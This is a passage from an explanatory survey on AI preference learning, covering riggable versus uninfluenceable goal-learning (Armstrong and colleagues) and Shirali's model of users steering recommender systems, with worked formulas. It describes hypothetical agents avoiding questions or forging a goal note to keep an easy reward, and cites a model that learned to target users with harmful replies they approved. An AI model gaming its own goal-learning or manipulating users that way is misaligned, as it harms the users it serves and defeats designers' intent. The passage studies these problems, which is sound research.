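| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

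The second row is the most worrying for preference elicitation. The agent can predict that both parents will say "doctor", but its goal changes only when it hears the answer. By not asking, it keeps treating the two goals as equally likely and goes for the easy reward. A shopping assistant with the same flaw might avoid asking about a requirement that would make its task harder.

In principle, any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to pursue the goal that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write the note itself. But if it is told to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the note.

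However, the designer has to define this hypothetical situation in advance. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious limitation for interactive systems, where users need to be able to correct mistakes. Carroll and colleagues point out that basing the goal on what a user would have wanted without the system also prevents her from benefiting from what she learns by using it.

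An uninfluenceable process also doesn't prevent the system from changing the user. The would-be poet's original ambition is a fixed fact, so an assistant gains nothing by trying to alter what it learns about that ambition, but it can still make him miserable by pursuing it.

### Users who try to steer the system

Users can also influence systems on purpose. Someone who wants fewer celebrity videos may skip one she would enjoy, hoping the site will stop recommending them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines when this effort is worthwhile. It builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a divided user, in which the user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item and her impulsive side decides for how long.

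In one of his examples, a woman wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening longer. The music service tries to maximise listening time, and many other users do want the singer. Suppose each recommendation of calm music is worth 5 to her and each one of the singer is worth 4. If she accepts everything, the service will keep playing the singer.

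She can refuse to listen when the service suggests the singer. This costs her 4 straight away but shows that she is not like the singer's other fans, and from then on the service plays calm music. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the current one. Accepting the singer every time is worth r(a)/(1 − γ) to her, where r(a) is the value of the tempting item. Refusing once and then getting the better item, worth r(b), gives her γr(b)/(1 − γ). She therefore does better by refusing if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b), or equivalently if

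1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

The left side is her effective horizon, roughly how many recommendations ahead she considers. In the example, it must be more than 5. It would need to be only 1.7 if the singer were worth 2 to her, but more than 10 if the singer were worth 4.5. Users therefore need to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one they want.

Shirali describes a user below the threshold as aligned to the algorithm's objective. Her interests do not change, but she behaves in a way that serves that objective and loses 1 with every recommendation. A user above the threshold takes a fixed loss at the start and then gets what she wants.

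This threshold applies when users like her are too few to affect what the service plays by default. If there are enough of them, she may not have to accept that initial loss. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for 30 minutes and calm music for 20. If she refuses the singer more than a third of the time, the singer averages less than 20 minutes, and calm music becomes the better choice for the service. If enough similar users do this, the service may start with calm music.

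Shirali proposes making it easier to send a signal, for example with a small button that expresses disinterest. Clicking it takes some effort but lets her show what she wants without refusing the singer altogether. With a signal that costs c, the required horizon falls to

[r(b) − (q × r(a) − c)] / (r(b) − r(a)),

where q is the listening time for the better item divided by that for the tempting one. Here q is 20/30, so if a click costs 0.5, she needs a horizon of about 2.8 instead of 5. The formula applies only if the click costs less than q × r(a), which is 2.7 in this case.

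These results are entirely theoretical. Shirali assumes that users know how much each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. A real user may not know why she sees a recommendation, or whether refusing it will have any effect. The people Williams and colleagues' model learned to target would probably find it especially hard to steer the system, since they approved of the replies that harmed them.

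The button works in Shirali's model because the service gains by responding to it. A user who clicks also refuses the singer often enough that calm music keeps her listening longer on average. If she clicked but went on listening to the singer as much as before, a service designed only to maximize listening time would gain nothing by playing anything else.
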